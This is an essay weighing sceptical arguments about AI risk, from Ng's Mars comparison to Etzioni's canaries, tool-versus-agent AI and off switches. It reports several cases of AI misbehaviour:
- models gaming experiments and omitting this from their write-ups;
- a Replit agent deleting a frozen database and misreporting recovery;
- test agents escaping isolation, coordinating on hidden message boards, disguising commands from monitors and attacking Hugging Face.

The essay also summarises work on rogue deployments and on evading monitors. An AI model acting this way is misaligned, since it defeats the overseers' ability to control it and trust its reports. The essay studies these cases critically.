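The best-known line in this debate comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on preventing overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a pressing problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to start now. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference covered by Fortune (2016) and to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017), where he added that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient".

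Ng thought human-level AI was so distant partly because the translation systems of 2015 had been trained on more English and Chinese than anybody could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn by a very different method that AI researchers had not yet found. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer, and that labelled data was in short supply. He was excited about learning from unlabelled data, but wrote that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

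The breakthrough came within a few years. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which nobody has to label. Ng's two statements were always in tension, because he couldn't know the breakthrough was centuries away if nobody could predict it. His point about translation has held up better, since models still need far more text than a person does, though they can learn a great deal by training on so much of it.

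The Mars comparison also makes preparation look sillier than it is. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a better comparison, in which people are planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

Yann LeCun made a similar remark in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, had just resigned and written that people urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they would first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He meant that a cat understands the physical world, remembers what has happened to it and plans its movements, and he thought language models did all of these badly. He may still be right about physical skill, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without a cat's physical skill.

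"Human-level" is a problematic condition because AI abilities are so uneven. METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, a factor of more than 1,400. However, the tasks come from a test suite, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates based on such benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He found the estimates 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures and 41 times longer than Google's.

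If "human-level" means matching people at everything, AI has not reached it, yet AI agents have broken into other people's computers without permission. If it means matching skilled people at many intellectual tasks, AI reached it some time ago. Either way, no one can still say that AI must become human-level before it does anything its makers forbid. Human-level intelligence could still be necessary for a catastrophic loss of control.

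Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Sheffield, proposed a stricter condition. In the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, he argued that surpassing unaided human intelligence would not be enough, because people will use AI too. A malevolent machine would have to outwit people together with "whatever loyal AI-tech we are able to command". He cited chess, where teams of humans and computers then played better than either did alone. A human partner now adds almost nothing to a strong chess program. His argument doesn't need the chess example, but it does assume that the AI people use will be loyal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October report in which OpenAI said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

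### Etzioni's warning signs

Unlike Ng and LeCun, Etzioni said what would change his mind. In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2020, he named four warning signs, which he called "canaries". He wrote that Ng was entirely correct until these signs began to appear, and that people would then have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what they did not want AI to do. Nearly seven years later, the four signs have appeared to different degrees.

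**Conversation.** Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He wrote that a substantive dialogue with Alexa on a rich topic would count as a dead canary. Chatbots have held such conversations since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so this condition has certainly been met.

Etzioni declined to use the full Turing test as a canary, because he thought a machine that could pass for a person would already be at the human level. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. GPT-4.5 could not do most human jobs, so at least a short version of the test is easier than Etzioni supposed.

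**Driving.** He said that this canary would keel over only when cars drove as well as people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers only areas that it chose and mapped. Cars have met his condition within those areas, but people can also drive in unfamiliar towns and in snow.

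**Medicine.** Etzioni's warning sign was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected. In a study that *Nature* published in 2025, Google's system AMIE held text interviews with actors playing patients and diagnosed them more accurately than 20 primary care doctors did. The warning sign has partly appeared, but actors with prepared symptoms are easier to diagnose than real patients, and a text system can't do a physical exam.

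**Setting its own learning problems.** A person who wants to be independent decides to learn to drive, notices that parking is the weak point and practises it. Etzioni wrote that machines could not even remotely do this. They can now do parts of it, such as planning an experiment, running it and changing course when it fails, but they are weakest at judging what is worth doing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

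AI has reached one of Etzioni's four canary milestones and, within limits, the one for driving. It has not reached the other two, but has made progress toward both. By Etzioni's rule, Ng's comparison stopped being correct in about 2022.

Etzioni's promise of ample time is harder to check, and he gave no argument for it. A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. He did not estimate how much time the signs would give or how long preparations would take, though he implied that the preparations would be quick. Four years after the first of his warning signs appeared, OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to choose such signs more systematically by having experts map which advances depend on which others. An advance that many others depend on is a better warning sign than one that is merely impressive.

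### Three narrow systems that did serious harm

AI does not have to be general or human-level to do harm. This is much easier to establish than how close AI is to being either, because narrow systems have done a great deal of harm and governments have investigated some of the cases thoroughly.

#### The Uber test car

The car in the 2018 crash that Huemer cited was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected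 an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to prevent braking for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

Several human decisions contributed. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was supposed to watch the road but was watching a television programme on a phone.

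In its November 2019 report, the board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak supervision, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

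The model selected people, and officials then handled their cases. If parents had made a small mistake, or could not prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents fell into debt, and many lost homes, jobs or marriages. Some of the worst cases began when officials investigated whole childcare agencies without using the model.

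A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the families had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A full parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The algorithm contributed to the scandal but did not cause it on its own.

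#### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so many people would not call it AI, although the AI Incident Database lists it. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing another 157.

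Indonesia's transport safety committee found nine contributing factors in the first crash. MCAS relied on a single sensor, Boeing had assumed that pilots would react faster than they did, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the system. A workshop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had not fully reported the same fault. A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated both crashes for 18 months and blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and concealment of problems, as well as lax regulation.

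None of these systems was general or anywhere near human-level, and two of them contributed to 347 deaths. In 2022, researchers showed that a narrow drug-discovery model could also be misused. Every inquiry put most of the blame on people, but people and a narrow system can still do this much harm together, so AI can be dangerous without general intelligence.

### What the incident counts measure

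The AI Incident Database collects such cases from news reports that members of the public submit and editors review. By the end of July 2026 it had reached incident 1618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton (2026) counted 148 from May to July. The entry numbers imply that another 109 were added from February to April. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October.

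The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, the latest from November 2026. In mid-September it listed about 17,629. The total is nearly twelve times the database's, mainly because the OECD uses software to scan the world's news and also counts hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. One entry from September is a speech in which China's minister of state security warned about AI.

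Wider use alone can push both counts up. If incidents rise by half while use triples, the risk per use has halved. The OECD uses the volume of news about AI as a rough substitute for a count of uses, and incidents have fallen as a share of that news even though the headline count has risen.

The number of entries also depends on how the editors work. Atherton explains that some entries come from reviewing old reporting, and that the summer batch includes a cluster from Kosovo and a number of incidents with self-driving vehicles. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing for this reason. Entries also vary in severity. A faked advertisement that nobody believed can count as much as the Dutch scandal, which harmed tens of thousands of families.

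The databases are better evidence of what kinds of harm reach the news. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the harm as deliberate in 51 per cent of incidents. Of the 426 incidents in its category for malicious use, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos, which is a very narrow task. MIT uses language models to sort the incidents, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

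### What generality adds

A sceptic who accepts all of this can still make a better claim, that the harm from narrow systems is sometimes terrible but always limited, and that only a general system could cause a catastrophic loss of control.

The three cases fit this well. MCAS came closest to a loss of control, since it overrode the pilots and they could not stop it in time. But it could only move part of an aircraft's tail. It could not lobby regulators, copy itself into another aircraft or hide the fault, and it caused no more deaths once regulators had grounded the 737 MAX. Uber's software likewise had no way to prevent the company from stopping its road tests after the crash. The Dutch model stayed in use for years only because officials did not withdraw it.

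General agents reach much further than narrow systems. The Chinese espionage group used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, to break into computer systems. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 went well beyond their assignment without anyone directing them to. They found their own way into Hugging Face, whereas MCAS could move the tail only because Boeing's engineers had connected it. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

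So far, narrow systems have the worse record for deaths and general agents for exceeding the limits set for them, as we would expect if the claim were true.

It needs two corrections, however. First, people set the limits on a narrow system, and they can set them very wide. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The system was not AI, and certainly not general. If its designers had connected it directly to the Soviet missiles, there would have been no useful limit on the harm. Bishop has a similar worry about armed robots on the Korean border.

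Software also doesn't need to be general to spread where nobody wants it. In November 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It got out of control within hours and disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris could not stop it. But the program had only a few ways of breaking into computers and could not find new ones, so it stopped spreading once administrators closed the holes it used.

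A more exact version of the claim is therefore that only a fairly general system could keep finding new ways forward as people closed off the old ones. Nothing in the record contradicts this, and it is probably true. It was reassuring as long as no such system existed. The agents of July 2026 kept finding new ways forward for days, though they met hardly any human opposition. Nobody knows how much more general a system would need to be to do the same against determined people.

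### AI that improves AI

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the classic picture of self-improvement, in which a machine designs a better machine, and that machine designs a better one still. Sceptics long thought this had little to do with real AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 considered it far from the field's core direction. He compared work on the safety of general AI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

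The leading AI companies now say they aim to automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

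In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. EconoTimes gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Task | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
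| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. But the researchers value the help. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents.

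These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 4.6 weeks, which is only about twice as fast. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. In its September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

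There are few independent measurements. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This result compares two models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with using no AI. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

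*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to Good's picture, in which the research group Epoch AI examined whether models could invent a new training method without help. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

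Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method seemed to give 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Epoch credited it with 15 per cent after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models also failed to match SDPO, although they had probably been trained on the SDPO paper.

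AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. For now, AI systems do a large and growing share of the work of improving AI, while people choose the direction and check the results. That checking is still necessary, given how the models in Epoch's test wrote up their work.

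Good's intelligence explosion has therefore not happened, and it was not needed for any of the harm so far. The Uber car, the Dutch model, MCAS and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not redesign themselves. Self-improvement matters more for how much warning people get. If AI doubles the speed of research, a danger that was ten years away is five years away, and the ample time Etzioni expected also shrinks unless safety work speeds up as much. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace, but its researchers' contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because of what its agents had done in July.

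## Permission to act and the off switch

Another common view is that even a very capable AI is only a tool. On this view, it becomes dangerous if people let it act on its own, connect it to the world and lose the ability to switch it off, and people can avoid doing any of these things. This view was largely right about where trouble would come from. But it was reassuring only while people kept AI systems from acting on their own, which they stopped doing in 2023.

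### Intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni made the best-known version of the argument in December 2014, in response to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the dystopian vision of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that expecting AI to start doing what it wants for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

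In a 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni used a two-by-two table to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night had high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, had high intelligence and low autonomy, since it chose its moves but couldn't decide to play a different game. Etzioni thought the danger lay in autonomy. Computer viruses aren't intelligent, but they do damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine. A weapon that launches itself is frightening because no human makes the decision, and more intelligence might make it safer by preventing mistakes.

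The distinction is a good one, but the lecture uses "autonomy" in two senses. AlphaGo lacked it because it could not choose its own goals, while a virus has it because it acts without anyone's approval. A virus can't choose its goals either, so if viruses are dangerous, a system that can't choose its goals can also be dangerous if somebody lets it run.

Etzioni had been thinking about this since at least 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote a paper on how to stop software agents from doing harm while carrying out orders. A commenter on a LessWrong post by SeekingEternity (2014) described it as one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety. In the 2017 lecture, he imagined telling an assistant to free up space on his hard drive. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and has no backup, then reports how much space it has saved. He also called for "an impregnable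 'Off' switch on any AI system".

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already turned a similar idea into a proposal for how to build AI. He complained that the institute, which later became MIRI, neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can ask for another.

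Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool and agent AI. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out A. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all software, and so build even a very powerful system as a tool. He argued that such a system would have no reason to trick anyone, and that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work.

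But if acting is a separate step, programmers can add it as easily as they can leave it out. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they answer reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The administrator said that learning to do this without causing a mess had taken long experience and many errors, and that the programs still sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

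Another commenter argued that an AI could be dangerous even if it remained a tool. Driving directions are easy to check, but people would want a very capable system for big, complicated plans, and they might follow a harmful plan without understanding it. So human approval is a safeguard only if the human can tell a bad plan from a good one.

Gwern argued that tool AIs would not remain tools, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to reach a decision and a person takes another ten to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from 20 minutes to 10. If the program becomes 100 times faster, removing the person cuts the total from about ten minutes to six seconds. The better the machine, the more a company gains by dropping the check, and the harder it is to compete with companies that have dropped it. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also tend to lose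 the skill to correct them.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run will learn more than one that takes what it is given. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can choose only to answer questions, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This reasoning is sound if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. If the advantage were small, regulation or fear of accidents might be enough to keep people using tools. Gwern accepts that these could slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to switch to persist.

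### How tools became agents

People also used to say that nobody would need to connect a powerful AI to the internet. Stuart Russell's list of flawed safety suggestions, which Yampolskiy reproduces, includes "Can't we just put it in a box?", where the box is a computer cut off from the outside world. In TIME in April 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, listed things that conventional wisdom had said not to do with powerful AI, including teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet and giving outside programs access to it. He complained that the industry had done all of them.

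ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it produced text and the user decided what to do with it. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use services such as Expedia and Instacart. A week later a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a program that gave OpenAI's existing model GPT-4 a goal and asked it for an action. The program carried out whatever action the model proposed, which was the step Karnofsky wanted to leave out, then reported the result back to the model and asked for the next action.

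By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each action. A "continuous mode" skipped the approvals, with a warning that this was potentially dangerous. Within days, someone used Auto-GPT to create "ChaosGPT" and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted on Twitter and got no further. Agents at this stage had already received permission to act, so people were safe only because the agents were not very good.

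By 2025 agents worked well enough to sell. OpenAI's Operator, released in January, used a web browser, and Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February, edited files and ran commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code asks for permission before many kinds of action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is a sensible way to supervise one agent, but it is much harder to do when supervising a hundred.

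By 2026 AI companies were running agents in large numbers, and OpenAI was training some of its models to delegate work to one another. Such groups act so fast that it is impractical for a person to approve every action. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in the two and a half days of the July attack. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed 49 hours to read and approve them.

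### The Replit database

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding its technical permissions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

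Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. When he asked what had happened, it wrote that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked" and run a command without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Earlier in the project it had filled a database with records for about 4,000 invented people.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it ran the command, because language models readily produce plausible accounts of their actions afterwards. The agent didn't have to break into anything, because Replit had given it access to the live database. Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze in conversation, but no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating live databases from those used in development, and worked on a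 mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

Etzioni's imaginary assistant had made nearly the same mistake eight years earlier. In both cases, the AI needed only permission to delete things, not the ability to choose its own goals.

### What METR found at four companies

Agents inside AI companies have more access than Lemkin's did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the Frontier Risk Report's findings on such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents were doing a significant amount of the companies' engineering. They could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

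METR considered whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company tried hard to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

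The companies' systems for monitoring their agents had caught a lot of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher tested this by working inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors didn't cover the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to defeat a monitor that reads it.

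That protection works only where a company uses it. OpenAI had such monitors on many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. When METR published its findings on 19 May 2026, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for a week.

### Turning it off

Yampolskiy answers the claim that people can always turn an AI off by pointing to computer viruses, which he regards as malevolent AI of very low capability and which nobody can simply turn off. The comparison is fair for software that has spread to other people's machines and for models that anyone can download and run, but less fair for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, like the one mainly responsible for the July attack. OpenAI's experience that summer is therefore a test of the off switch under favourable conditions.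 The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Posted the first message, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission through a shared internal service | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Investigated an alert, traced it to a test and decided not to stop the test |
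| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert |
| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the attack and blocked the test from running |
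| 23–29 July | | Shut down the main model and its close relatives |

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and within four days of the last alert it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model. Unlike the researchers who tested shutdown resistance, OpenAI didn't need the agents to cooperate, because it controlled the computers they ran on. Even so, staff later found another version of the model still in use, and shut it down on 29 July. An off switch has to stop every copy of a model, and a company with many versions may not know where they all are.

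It was much harder to notice that anything needed stopping. OpenAI blocked the test 69 days after the first message. Some employees had seen part of the problem in late May. On 27 June, responders identified the message board itself, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The people who led the response in early July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of these signals.

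OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly by accident. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised a talk by the company, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI.

Partial measures worked less well than switching everything off. In early July, OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about, and rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, and they soon had a new board. These agents had trained during the weeks when the old board existed, so deleting it did not remove the habit. On 19 July, agents on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.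 Switching off only the model that had led the attack would not have prevented this.

Software with no intelligence can expose the same weakness. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders on 1 August 2012 and lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. Once the losses began, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. They could have switched the system off at any time, but they didn't know what was wrong with it.

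On 27 June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under a rule OpenAI has since introduced, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even this may be too slow, because on 11 July the agents took only 26 minutes to go from first getting secrets out of a Hugging Face server to posting its credentials on the message board. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

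The company wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn suggested similar "tripwires", which would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms and which the AI would not know about.

A tripwire avoids the delay, but it still has to detect bad behaviour. Greenblatt reports that agents disguised the commands they were running in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though always on a small scale. Automatic shutdowns will also interrupt harmless work. In response to the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, which it says caused "significant cost and delays". The economic pressure Gwern described applies to the off switch too, because a company loses money whenever a sensitive tripwire raises a false alarm.

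### What limits on permission can do

AI doesn't need autonomy to cause accidents or to help people do harm. Police facial recognition programs are tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they rank photographs and leave the decision to a person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours after such a program wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to blurry video of a shoplifter. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. The same year, fraudsters used deepfake video of company executives to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. The Dutch benefits model and the program that listed possible chemical weapons did not act on their own either.

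Limits on permission are much more useful against unauthorised acts, because a system cannot overstep if it is unable to act. But an instruction like Lemkin's freeze is a weaker limit than a technical barrier, which a separate live database would have provided.

Barriers can also fail. OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet during the tests, but for convenience it let them install software through an internal service that was itself connected, and the agents got out through that service. The old assurance about the internet therefore failed both because companies connected most of their systems on purpose, to make them more useful, and because some agents that were meant to stay disconnected got out. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment. But agents often need software and information from outside to do their work, so there will be pressure to loosen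 stricter isolation again.

Etzioni can fairly say that events have borne out his warning about autonomy, but his reassurances have held up less well. In the 2017 lecture, he joked that a hundred self-driving cars were not going to band together and take over the White House. Nine years later, several hundred agents did band together to attack Hugging Face, although that was a much less ambitious goal.

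For a catastrophic loss of control to happen, AI systems would still have to gain the ability to act and keep it after people tried to take it away. Companies now routinely give AI systems the ability to act. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have kept that ability if people were determined to shut them down, and what happened at OpenAI in July fits that judgement. But OpenAI owned the computers and could stop the tests without interrupting a service anyone relied on. A hospital or army that depended on its agents every day might hesitate to switch them off, even if the off switch worked.

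## Long-term goals and strategic awareness

AI systems that kept power despite people's efforts to take it back would presumably have to be trying to keep it. People who warn about AI have therefore named necessary conditions of their own, and these deserve the same test as the sceptics' conditions. If one of them really is necessary and today's systems lack it, that is a good reason to worry less, at least for now.

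### Carlsmith's three properties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity. He concentrated on systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
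- **Agentic planning.** It uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carries them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

A system with strategic awareness could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only a Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

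Carlsmith chose these properties because he thought systems that seek power were the most likely route to a permanent catastrophe. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can also do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people step in.

The conditions on his list are weaker than many sceptics assume. They don't require human-level intelligence, self-improvement or long-term goals, and even a system that can only answer questions might meet them. He deliberately chose a low capability threshold so that it would be closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, and he doubts that any threshold is both.

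He then built an argument with six premises and gave each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises |
| --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
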